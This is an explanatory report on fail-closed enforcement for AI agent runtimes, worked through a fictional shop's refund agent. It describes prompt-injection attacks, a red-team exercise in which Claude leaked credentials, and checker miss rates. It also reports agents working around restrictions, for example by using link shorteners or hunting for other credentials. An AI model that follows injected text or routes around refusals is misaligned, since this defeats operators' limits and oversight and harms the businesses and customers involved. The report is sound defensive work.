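# Fail-closed design for autonomous AI agent runtimes: ephemeral functions, scale-to-zero and governed concurrency

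## What an agent runtime is and what failing closed means

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that acts on the model's output, such as by looking up a record, sending a message or paying out money. The agent runtime is the software and infrastructure that run the agent around its calls to the model. It stores the conversation, carries out the actions, holds the passwords and keys they require, and enforces the operator's limits. A fail-closed runtime refuses an action when the check that decides whether to allow it malfunctions or gives no answer. Agents need such checks more than chatbots do. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agent guardrails, an agent's effects on the outside world may be irreversible, and text from untrusted sources can steer what it proposes to do.

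The example used throughout is a fictional shop with made-up figures. The shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds of up to €200 each and send email. The team the agent works for may refund at most €1,000 a day.

### One refund, from message to reply

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a €60 refund. The runtime opens a session, which covers every step in this conversation, and writes the message to the session log. The log is durable. It is also append-only, which means software can add entries but cannot alter old ones.

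The harness is the loop that sends the conversation to the model and routes the actions the model requests. It then sends the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. The model cannot open the order database itself. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs (here the order lookup and an order number), and other software has to carry it out.

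In the shop's runtime, that other software is a small lookup program. It runs in a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts which files, network addresses and processes the code inside can use. An execution environment is the process, container or virtual machine in which agent code runs, with or without such restrictions.

The order database requires a credential, and it matters where the runtime keeps it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service in which the session, the harness and the sandbox shared one container, with the credentials inside. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to steal the tokens and start new, unrestricted sessions with them. Anthropic's engineers moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. For custom tools, a vault now holds them, and a proxy (a go-between program)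 fetches the right one for the session and makes the outside call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness handles it. The shop copies this arrangement and also uses its proxy as the enforcement point, the component outside the agent that every action must pass before it takes effect.

The order record goes into the log and the conversation, and the harness calls the model again. A step is one pass of the loop, made up of a model call and any tool calls that follow from it. In the second step, the model requests a refund of €60. The proxy checks that the refund is no more than €200 and that it would not take today's total, now €700, over €1,000. Both conditions hold, so the proxy calls the payment service and the total rises to €760. In the third step, the agent emails a receipt. In the fourth, the model writes a closing reply and requests no tool, so the harness delivers the reply to the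 customer and the loop ends.

That is four model calls and three tool calls for one kettle. Agents on longer jobs make far more. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A check can be missing, slow or wrong at any of these calls.

Here, "harness" means the loop alone, as it does in Anthropic's account. This narrow sense makes it possible to describe a check as outside the harness, where a fault in the loop cannot switch it off. Many writers use the word more broadly. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as part of the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four elements: the loop, a tool interface, management of what the model sees, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. *Towards Portable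 Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) also includes checkpoints, retries and timeouts.

### Failing closed and failing open

Suppose an electronic lock on an office door checks each badge against a server. If the server is down, the lock can't verify a badge, and what happens next depends on what its designer chose in advance. The lock fails closed if the door stays shut and fails open if the door opens.

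A firewall passes or drops network traffic according to rules. If it crashes or cannot load its rules, it can either drop everything, which takes the business offline, or pass everything unfiltered. Some equipment is designed to keep passing traffic when it fails. *CWE-636*, the entry on failing open in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, gives the example of a network switch, which normally delivers traffic only to the machine that should receive it. When the switch's address table overflows, as it may under attack, the switch can fall back to broadcasting, which lets an eavesdropper receive all the traffic. According to MITRE, designers make such products "fail functional" to keep administration and support costs down.

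Now suppose the database with the shop's running total does not respond when the kettle refund comes up. If the proxy fails closed, no money moves, the tool call returns an error, and the customer hears that a colleague will follow up. If it fails open, the €60 is refunded, and the team's total may be €760 or well past its limit.

Whether a system should fail open or closed depends on what it protects. A fire exit must unlock when the power fails because it protects the people inside, while a vault must stay locked because it protects its contents. Engineers often call the first behaviour fail-safe and the second fail-secure. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, covers both with the principle of "protective failure", under which a component's failure should neither cause an unacceptable loss nor set off another chain of events that does.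 The designer therefore has to decide which loss would be unacceptable before choosing whether the component fails open or closed.

Some machines cannot safely do nothing when they fail. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, found designs in which a drone that detects a fault opens a parachute, lands or flies home, whereas some ground robots can simply stop moving. The refund agent is an easier case because a late refund annoys the customer but staff can pay it the next day, while money refunded by mistake may be impossible to recover. If the same agent had to email customers that their kettles could catch fire, withholding the message would be the dangerous choice. One agent may therefore need to fail closed for some actions and open for others.

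### Permission rather than exclusion

Failing closed follows a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", a 1975 tutorial on keeping the users of a shared computer out of one another's data. It is one of the tutorial's eight design principles and is called fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited the suggestion to E. Glaser in 1965. Everyone starts with no access, and the system identifies the conditions that grant it. The opposite approach allows access except in listed cases, so anything missing from the list by mistake stays open.

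The shop's list of permissions covers only lookups, refunds and email. If the model requests a change to a customer's delivery address, the proxy blocks the request without anyone at the shop having to foresee it.

Developers can easily make code fail open by accident. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. One is in STORM, a research program that writes articles. STORM asks a model whether a user's proposed topic is acceptable and tells it to answer only yes or no. The code approves the topic unless the reply begins with "No", so it also approves the topic when the model replies with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer. Checking for a leading "Yes" instead would reject both replies and take no more code.

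### Two meanings that often get mixed up

People use "fail closed" to describe both a system that denies whatever no rule permits and one that denies when its checking mechanism breaks. The first is better called deny-by-default, and "fail closed" here always has the second meaning. Deny-by-default covers the address change, because the check works and finds no permission. It doesn't cover the kettle refund when the running total is unavailable, because a rule does permit refunds but nobody can tell whether its condition holds. The system must fail closed on error to deny that refund.

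Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is to deny access by default. Ruohonen writes that fallback and termination designs "were not considered by Saltzer and Schroeder", though he accepts them under the same heading. He is nearly right. Saltzer and Schroeder do observe in their 1975 paper that a mistake in a permission-based mechanism tends to result in refusal, but they mean mistakes in design or implementation, not a sound check that crashes or stops responding when a decision is needed. NIST has a separate principle for each case, with "protective defaults" covering the configuration in which a system ships and "protective failure" covering what happens when part of it breaks.

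A runtime can deny by default without failing closed on error, or fail closed on error without denying by default. It can also do neither at the same gate, and an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, comes close to this. The check sends a proposed tool call to a model, which compares it with a security policy and decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. Weng and colleagues found that the code returns "allow" when the model's reply is empty or cannot be parsed, and when the request itself fails. Five of its six return paths allow the call. If a tool has no policy, the code checks the call against an empty one. Two later guards do fail closed when a checker raises an error, but they never take effect because the policy check returns an ordinary "allow" for every failure instead of raising an error.

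Weng and colleagues counted 146 of these fail-open gaps across 30 of the 40 systems. The count is better evidence of how common failing open is than of how dangerous it is, which depends on what the check was guarding. Only 23 of the gaps were technically exploitable, and enforcing the missing check would have even narrowed the attack in only one case.

### Serverless, stateless, scale-to-zero, concurrent

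A serverless function is a piece of code that a cloud platform runs when an event arrives, such as a customer's message. The platform's staff maintain the servers, so the shop doesn't have to. Each run is called an invocation, and the shop could run each step of the refund conversation as a separate invocation. The execution environment is ephemeral if the platform creates it for one piece of work and destroys it afterwards. A serverless function's environment is not always ephemeral, because the platform may reuse it for the next invocation. The security case for short-lived environments is older than agents. NIST uses the term "least persistence" for starting software just before it is needed and removing it afterwards, which shortens its exposure to attack and makes it easier to return to a known state. NIST adds that there must be a trusted copy to start from. If an attacker has tampered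 with that copy, every fresh environment starts out compromised.

Stateless code keeps nothing in the running process that a later invocation needs. The state of the kettle conversation is in the session log instead. In the system described in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log contains every model call, tool call and result. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. A fail-closed runtime needs this log because a refusal halfway through a task leaves work unfinished, and a person or program must be able to find out where it stopped.

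Scale-to-zero means running no instances when there is no work and starting one when work arrives. At four in the morning, when no customers are writing, the shop's agent isn't running, so the shop pays no per-minute charge for it and there is no live agent to break into. The log, the vault and the service that listens for messages remain. The drawback is the cold start, the delay while a new environment starts. Cold starts also make a check more likely to be late. If the enforcement point scales to zero too, the first refund of the morning may arrive before the check is ready. A timeout that defaults to "allow" would then fail open every day, even without an attacker or a crash.

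Concurrency is the number of invocations, or agents, running at the same time. Serverless platforms usually add instances as events arrive, so twenty complaints at once can start twenty copies of the refund agent. Together they may pay out €4,000 even if each stays within the €200 limit. A shared total does not by itself prevent overspending. If two copies both read a total of €900 and each then approves a refund of €80, the team ends the day at €1,060 even though each copy followed the rule. In this report, governed concurrency means enforced limits on how many agents run at once and on what they may do together.

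### An agent under attack and an agent in error

The design has to handle two failures. In the first, an attacker steers the agent, typically by prompt injection, which is text in the agent's input that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, a customer's message might contain a paragraph written to look like a policy update, telling the agent to refund €200 on each of the sender's last five orders. On a day with no earlier refunds, all five would pass, because each is within the limit for a single refund and their total does not exceed the daily limit of €1,000.

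In the second failure, the agent makes the mistake on its own. The order record shows a price of €19,50, with a decimal comma, and the model requests a refund of €195. This request also passes. In both cases, the limits cap the loss but don't prevent it.

Many of the documented failures can happen without an attacker. Weng and colleagues traced the exploitable gaps in the 40 systems they studied to 60 mechanisms, of which 38 need an attacker, 5 need only a model error and 17 can start either way. The 22 that require no attacker probably understate how common plain error is, because the researchers were looking for security holes. In all five test runs of JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, the model chose a tool it had not been offered by making up an identifier that happened to exist in the full catalogue. Attacks and errors can also combine. Codewhale, a coding agent, executes a model's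 reply as Python if the reply contains a certain marker. In one test the model mentioned the marker while refusing an attacker's request, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

The two failures look alike at the enforcement point. The proxy cannot distinguish a €200 refund request caused by a stranger's instructions from one caused by a misread comma, and it doesn't need to in order to apply a limit. The failures differ in which defences work against them. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that protection mechanisms are useful against mistakes, whereas a mechanism against mistakes offers little protection if someone can deliberately bypass it. A line in the agent's instructions to double-check amounts may well catch the €195 refund, but an attacker's text can override that line. The limits on refunds therefore have to sit in the proxy, where nothing in the conversation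 can change them.

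## The case for and against refusing by default

A runtime that fails closed will sometimes deny a refund to a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, while one that fails open will sometimes pay a fraudster. The choice between them depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose the check on an action has failed, and the runtime must either refuse the action or let it through unchecked. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of refusing an action that was in fact good. Refusing a harmful action costs nothing, and neither does allowing a good one. On average, letting the action through costs p × H and refusing it costs (1 − p) × C. Refusal is cheaper when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

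p > C / (C + H)

In the shop's invented figures, C is €5, which covers a colleague's time to handle the request the next day and a little lost goodwill. If a wrongful refund costs the full €200, the threshold is 5/205, or about 2.4%, so the proxy should refuse if more than about one such request in forty would be harmful. For an order lookup, H is only €2, because the lookup returns only the orders of the customer in the conversation. The threshold is then 5/7, or about 71%. Few lookups are that likely to be harmful, so the shop does better to let them through when the check is down. The same agent can reasonably fail closed for refunds and open for lookups.

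The answer depends heavily on H, which is easy to set too low. If the lookup could open any customer's order, one bad request might disclose a stranger's address. If H is €100, the threshold falls below 5%.

Even €200 may be too low an estimate of the loss from allowing a refund. While the database with the running total is down, a proxy that fails open can still enforce the €200 limit on each refund but not the €1,000 daily limit. Suppose that during an hour-long outage four genuine customers ask for refunds, and a fraudster may notice the gap and make fifty requests for €200 each. Refusing everyone costs €20. Letting everyone through costs €10,000 if the fraudster is there, so refusal is cheaper when the chance of fraud exceeds 0.2%. The formula also treats one loss of €10,000 as no worse than two thousand losses of €5. A shop that could not survive the large loss should refuse at a lower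 chance of fraud than the formula gives.

### The probability of harm once a check has failed

The shop might estimate p from its ordinary records. If one refund request in 200 is fraudulent or mistaken, p is 0.5%, well under the 2.4% threshold, and failing open looks cheaper.

But the fallback applies only to requests whose check failed, and these can include a larger share of harmful requests than usual. Suppose the check fails for one in 1,000 good requests but one in ten harmful ones, because some attackers know how to break it. Out of 200,000 requests, 199,000 are good, and the check fails for 199 of them. The other 1,000 are harmful, and the check fails for 100 of them. A third of the 299 unchecked requests are therefore harmful, and at that rate refusal is cheaper for any refund above about €10.

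Even much less capable attackers would change the answer. With the same records, refusing a €200 refund becomes the cheaper choice once harmful requests are about five times as likely as good ones to encounter a failed check.

An attacker can make the check fail, for example by flooding the service behind it until it times out, or by writing a message that makes a model-based checker, such as Gemini CLI's, give a reply that the code cannot parse. An agent can also cause the failure on its own. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a control layer that their company, Aurite AI, built to authorise agents' actions. They point out that a person who is refused reads the error and stops, whereas an agent that attempts an action the platform cannot govern is the one that retries hardest. Their log of such attempts therefore keeps one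 row for each type of action, rather than one for each attempt, so that an agent stuck in a loop cannot fill it. Such retries could also overload a check.

Some failures are not evidence that a request is bad. A cold start delays good and bad requests alike, so p, the chance that a delayed request is bad, stays at 0.5%, and letting a single €200 refund through would be cheaper on average than refusing it. But the proxy would have to know that a cold start caused the delay, and anyone who discovered that the first refund of the morning goes unchecked could make sure theirs was first.

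A default, whether to refuse or to allow, takes effect only if the runtime detects the failure. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier in their own system verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They attribute this to status signals that treated the absence of an error as proof of health, so a disconnected component looked the same as a working one.

### What the other safeguards miss

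Failing open would be easier to defend if something else reliably caught the bad refund. The shop could ask a person to approve each refund, rely on the model to resist prompt injection, or have a second model review the first one's proposals. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gave figures for all three. Each figure measures something different, and none is an estimate of p.

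Usage data show that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of its permission prompts. This is not an error rate, since most of the requests were probably safe. Anthropic is concerned that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested that concern. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were working in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, but that does not easily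 explain the decline within sessions. By then the approval rate among real users had risen to 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

The injection figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company, that measures how often hostile text can take over an agent. Against Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, about 5–6% succeeded. Repetition alone could account for that rise, because 100 independent tries at 0.1% would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. The higher figure is more relevant to a shop, because anyone can write to customer services a hundred times.

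Newer models have done better. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's automatic checker switched on. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the models under test. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent with automatic review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

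The checker, called auto mode, is a model that reviews an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic's May figure, it catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* bases this figure on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The checker let 17% of them through, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the checker treated the request as permission to overwrite the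 project's history.

These safeguards also overlap, so adding another may provide little extra protection. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including all but six of those the humans refused. If an action had needed approval from both, 110 of the commands would still have passed, compared with 116 for auto mode alone.

A model's own resistance gives almost no protection against some attacks. During an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences rely on what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's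 environment would have stopped the theft.

Good safeguards of this kind make refusing by default less urgent, because fewer harmful requests reach the proxy and p starts lower. But they don't stop an attacker who has got past the model from breaking the proxy's check, and such an attacker has a strong reason to try.

### Outages and systems that must keep running

The obvious objection to refusing by default is lost service, which Oswal and Cadeddu raise against their own design. If the component that authorises actions becomes unreachable, every agent under its control stops. They accept this because, they argue, a layer that fails open is one whose "guarantees hold only when nothing is wrong". They add that the control layer must then be as dependable as the most critical thing it governs. Their preference rests on reasoning, as their system runs in a few private pilots and they publish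 no measurements of outages.

Refusing by default costs the shop little. If it receives 450 good refund requests a month and the check is available 99.9% of the time, the check is down for about 43 minutes a month. The proxy then refuses about one good request every two months, at a cost of €5. Even at 99% availability, the refusals would cost about €22 a month, far less than one wrongful €200 refund.

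The objection is stronger when many agents depend on the same check. A colleague can deal with one stalled refund in a few minutes, but no team can deal with ten thousand at once, so C rises with the number of agents that stop together. C should also include the cost of any work that a refusal leaves half done.

One remedy is to make less of the system depend on the part that can fail. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the user's other files. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic's engineers moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside, so the agent could still talk to the user and help diagnose the fault. The company judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confined the code. Similarly,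 when the shop's running total is unavailable, the agent can keep answering questions and looking up orders, and refuse only the refunds.

Other systems must keep operating because stopping is dangerous, as with the kettle fire warning, and C is then very large. If withholding a genuine warning costs €10,000 and sending a mistaken one costs €50, refusal is cheaper only when p exceeds 99.5%, so the warning should go out even if its check is down. The shop must not let the agent decide which messages are urgent, because an attacker would then describe every request as an emergency. The exemption has to cover a particular action the shop chose in advance, such as sending a fixed safety notice to customers who bought the product.

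Some agents don't need the whole apparatus. Oswal and Cadeddu say that checks inside the agent's own process are simpler, faster and sufficient if three conditions hold: the set of actions is small and known in advance, everything runs within one organisation's trust boundary, and nobody outside will ever need proof of what the agent did. The refund agent meets the first condition because it has only three actions. It fails the second because it takes input from strangers, and it may not meet the third because a disputed refund could easily require such proof.

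### People who switch the control off

Users may turn off a control that interrupts them too often. Anthropic's August 2026 figures for Claude Code show that about 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

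Those users were avoiding questions rather than refusals, and many were working on their own machines. Still, a manager whose staff complain about stranded refunds has much the same motive to disable a check. The shop can include that risk in C. If each needless refusal carries a 1% chance that someone disables a check worth €1,000 to the shop, C rises from €5 to €15, and the threshold for a €200 refund rises from 2.4% to about 7%. At the 33% estimated above, failing closed is still the better choice, but by a smaller margin.

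The better response is to refuse less often when the check is working, so that people have little reason to resent it. However, this lets more harmful actions through, as auto mode's test results show. Its fast first stage, which Anthropic told to lean towards blocking, mistakenly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. With both stages running, mistaken blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. If a mistaken block costs the shop €5 and a miss costs it €200, running both stages is cheaper as long as fewer than about 1.9% of actions are harmful. This calculation leaves out the users who would have switched off the first stage alone because it blocked so many ordinary actions.

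Containment can reduce the friction without this trade-off. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked network access by default and confined changes to the project's folder, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it.

It also matters who can override the default. A developer using Claude Code can usually change the permission mode with a keystroke, but the refund agent's customers cannot reconfigure the proxy. The shop can also require a second person's approval before anyone on the refund team reconfigures it.

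### Agents that look for another route

An agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle and try something else, whereas the calculation so far assumes that a refused action doesn't happen. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as attributing most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic said that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. These cases show that the behaviour occurs outside artificial puzzles, but not how often a refusal provokes it.

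Suppose a refusal leads, with probability r, to a workaround that costs W. Refusal is then cheaper when p exceeds (C + rW) / (C + H). For a €200 refund, if r is 1% and the workaround costs €200, the threshold rises from 2.4% to 3.4%. If the workaround costs €10,000, perhaps because the agent has found a key that gives it direct access to the payment service, the threshold rises to 51% and refusing is no longer clearly right.

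Failing open is a poor answer to this, because ordinary errors provoke workarounds too. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. In another, an agent that met a login error began searching the machine for other credentials. Designers can make W small even though they can't remove every obstacle that might prompt a workaround. The shop's vault and proxy do this by leaving the agent no payment key to find.

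The runtime can also limit how long the agent keeps trying. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. An agent may ignore that instruction, so auto mode also counts refusals. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the model and calls in a person, or ends the process if nobody is there. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch on every request, so an operator can stop an agent at its next action without waiting for its credentials to expire.

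Neither measure catches a workaround that uses only permitted actions. If the proxy refuses the kettle refund because the running total is unavailable, the agent can still email the customer and might say that the €60 is on its way. No money has moved, but the shop may feel obliged to honour the promise. When the shop decides how refunds should fail, it therefore has to consider what the agent can still say by email.

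## Checking each action before it takes effect

Refunds and emails must pass through the proxy before they take effect. The kettle refund needs more checks than an email.

### A refund's path through the proxy

The agent's environment must first prove its identity by connecting to the proxy over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side verifies the other's certificate. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the hosting platform issues the agent's credential after observing facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it runs and under which service account. The credential expires within minutes. The proxy takes the agent's identity from this connection rather than from the request, where an agent could give another agent's name.

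*Five Questions, Five Drills* (Wiggers, 2026) includes a gateway configuration for a test agent on Microsoft's cloud. The gateway tracks a per-minute limit on model use by the agent's verified identity, but it tracks each task's hourly quota by a label that the agent's own software supplies. A compromised agent could escape the hourly quota by inventing a new label for every call, but it would still be subject to the per-minute limit.

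The model's request arrives as text, which the proxy parses into an order number, an amount and a currency. A strict parser accepts exactly one amount, in whole cents, and rejects missing, repeated or unexpected fields. The proxy then forwards only the parsed values. If it forwarded the original text, the payment service might parse an ambiguous amount differently and pay a sum that the proxy never approved.

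Next, the proxy finds the shop's definition of a refund, which lists a refund's required arguments and the rules that apply to it. When the shop changes this definition, perhaps by raising the limit, Oswal and Cadeddu's design adds a new version and leaves the published one unaltered. Each log entry points to the version in force at the time, so an auditor can tell which rules applied.

A policy engine then compares the request with the operator's rules and decides whether to allow it. It checks the €200 limit and today's total, which every copy of the agent shares. An additional rule that no refund may exceed the price the customer paid would have caught the misread comma. The proxy has to look up that price itself in the order database, because a confused or compromised agent could supply a price to match its request.

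The proxy logs its decision before it issues the refund, because a crash between the two steps could otherwise leave a refund with no record. It then gets the payment key from the vault and issues the refund itself. The first log entry shows only that the proxy allowed the refund, so it adds a second when the payment service replies.

In outline, the code looks like this:

```
handle(connection, request):
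    try:
        caller   = verify_identity(connection)
        call     = parse(request)
        action   = find_definition(call.name)
        args     = validate(call.arguments, action)
        decision = "deny"
        if read_stop_switch(caller) == "running":
            decision = evaluate_policy(caller, action, args)
        write_to_log(caller, action, args, decision)
    on any error or timeout:
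        return refuse("check failed")

    if decision == "allow":
        return release(action, args)
    return refuse("not permitted")
```

Any error before the release ends in refusal, and so does any decision other than the exact word "allow", including an empty reply or a misspelling. An error during the release needs different handling, because the payment service may already have moved the money.

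### When part of the check fails

| Failure | Response | What may still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown action | Refuse it and show it to the operator | Nothing |
| Malformed arguments | Refuse and return the error to the model | Nothing |
| Expired identity | Refuse until the agent presents a fresh credential | Nothing |
| Policy engine timeout | Refuse once the deadline passes | Lookups of the customer's own orders; the fixed safety notice |
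| Unreachable budget store | Refuse refunds | Lookups; the safety notice; a fixed email saying a colleague will reply |
| Failed audit write | Refuse refunds and ordinary emails | Lookups and the safety notice, if the proxy can save the entry elsewhere |

The runtime should always refuse requests with unknown actions, malformed arguments or expired credentials. In these cases the check has worked and found a problem, so letting the request through would mean ignoring the result. Refusal also does little harm, since the model can correct its arguments and the platform can issue a new credential.

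When the policy engine times out before judging a request, refunds should wait, but lookups can go ahead as long as the lookup program itself shows only the customer's own orders. The shop should write each exemption into the action's definition as an explicit "allow" for one named failure. When that failure occurs, the proxy allows the action. It refuses any action that has no entry for the failure.

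If the budget store is unreachable, the policy engine can still check emails, but the agent might promise a refund that the shop cannot yet approve. Limiting the agent to a fixed message prevents this.

It is harder to decide what the proxy should do when a log write fails. The proxy logs every action, so if it refused each one it couldn't log, a full disk would stop the whole service. But if refunds continued, an attacker who filled the disk could take money without leaving a record. Two small open-source projects block the action. CapFence's *Failure Behavior* has the calling program treat a failed audit write as a refusal, and the gateway in the *Fail-closed behavior guide* treats it as a denial. Blocking is right for refunds. A lookup moves no money, so the shop can let it through if the proxy saves the entry on its own disk and alerts someone.

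### Why the check belongs outside the agent

Oswal and Cadeddu regard checks inside the agent's own process as the most common approach and structurally the weakest. Anything that crashes or compromises the agent can also disable the check. The same team changes the agent and the check in the same release, under the same pressure, and a customer who disputes a refund has little reason to trust a record that the agent's own process produced. The coding agent Codewhale ran fragments of a model's reply as Python. Code like that, if it runs inside the agent's process, may be able to overwrite the variable that holds the refund limit.

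Moving the check outside the agent's sandbox doesn't help if the agent can get an exception from it. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user's click, can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. In the first version of Claude Cowork, no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant exceptions.

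The proxy must also be the only route to the payment service. In an example from Oswal and Cadeddu's system, a support agent asks permission to email a summary, receives the decision, and then proceeds or stops. An attacker-controlled agent could ignore a refusal if it had another way to send the email. The refund agent has no payment key, so it cannot pay anyone without the proxy.

A custom proxy is itself a risk. Anthropic found that established components such as virtual machines proved reliable across its products, while flaws appeared in the parts its own engineers had written, including a proxy that checked only where traffic was going.

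### Judging arguments as well as destinations

That proxy limited the internet addresses Claude Cowork could reach, but it allowed Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's documents through that API into an attacker's account. The proxy let the documents through because the address was on its list. Anthropic's engineers added a check that passes only requests carrying the session's own credential. The company now suggests treating an allowed address as permission to use every function available there.

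Likewise, a rule that lets an agent reach a payment service allows both a €6 refund and a €6,000 one. Oswal and Cadeddu make this point about API gateways, which can allow or block a route but usually don't restrict who receives an email or how much money moves. A worked example from Microsoft checks the recipient before the email tool runs and blocks email to anyone outside the company. The shop can be stricter and allow email only to the address on the customer's order.

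Free text is harder to check than an address or an amount, because no simple rule can reliably detect a promise of €60 in a paragraph. The shop could require a fixed template for any email about money and have the proxy fill in the amount of a refund that has already gone through.

The policy engine has to see the values it judges, which creates a privacy risk. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that denying by default does not limit how much data the engine receives. If an operator makes another field visible to it, no action fails and nobody notices. The shop's rule on recipients needs the customer's address but not the text of the message.

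### Learning from refused actions

Oswal and Cadeddu's *Five Primitives* observes that conventional access controls are designed for users and services that someone has registered beforehand. But an agent may exist for a single task, anyone who can call an API can create one, and its model may choose actions that no policy author foresaw. The five primitives cover whether the operator knows the agent exists (discovery), what it provably is (identity), whether it may do what it requests (governance), what happened (attestation) and what the agent is made of (supply chain).

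Their system uses refusals to find gaps in its policy. Suppose the refund agent's model requests a change of delivery address. The enforcement point has no definition for that action, so it refuses the request and adds it to a list. An operator can then define the action and set rules for it, after which agents can use it. Repeated attempts share one entry, which holds the names of the arguments but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. If the recording fails, the system still refuses the request, and the operator loses only the record of that attempt.

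The list needs careful reading because frequent attempts to change addresses look the same in it whether they come from customers who have moved house or from fraudsters redirecting parcels.

For attestation, each log entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint) that links it to earlier entries and makes later changes detectable. The system signs each entry with the customer organisation's key, and the customer can export the records and verify them without the vendor's software. Someone with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history, but anyone holding an earlier export could prove that it had been changed.

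The stop switch must be quick to read because the enforcement point reads it on every authorization and operators hesitate to use a slow one. Withdrawing permissions instead can be slow. Wiggers removed his test agent's permission to read a storage container, then tried a read every ten seconds. Six reads succeeded before access ended, 60 seconds after the change. According to the Microsoft documentation he cites, such changes can take up to ten minutes. During such a delay, the refund agent could use up the day's €1,000 with five €200 refunds.

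Wiggers put his stop switch in the gateway between the agent and the model. There it blocks the next model call, but it can't stop a tool call the model has already requested, because that call does not pass through the gateway. The refund agent therefore needs its switch at the proxy. Wiggers's gateway also blocks only the agents on a stop list, so a mistyped entry leaves the agent running. The pseudocode above requires the value "running", so a missing or misspelt value stops the agent.

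Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge several drawbacks. Every action waits for a network round trip, a policy decision and a durable write to the log. If the system also signs each entry before replying, requests queue and the slowest take even longer. Signing a moment later is faster but delays the detection of tampering, so they treat the choice as a security decision. Each agent also needs a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside it and renews its credentials. They call this requirement their largest obstacle to adoption. A governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though later agents can reuse most of it. The last drawback is the loss of service during outages, discussed above.

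The paper states that it is not an evaluation. It reports no latency figures and no count of harmful actions stopped, so it supports the reasoning behind the design but cannot show how well the design works. The system is also incomplete. The supply-chain check does not run when an agent requests an action, and nothing yet uses the software for finding unregistered agents, so the enforcement point cannot detect an agent that never contacts it.

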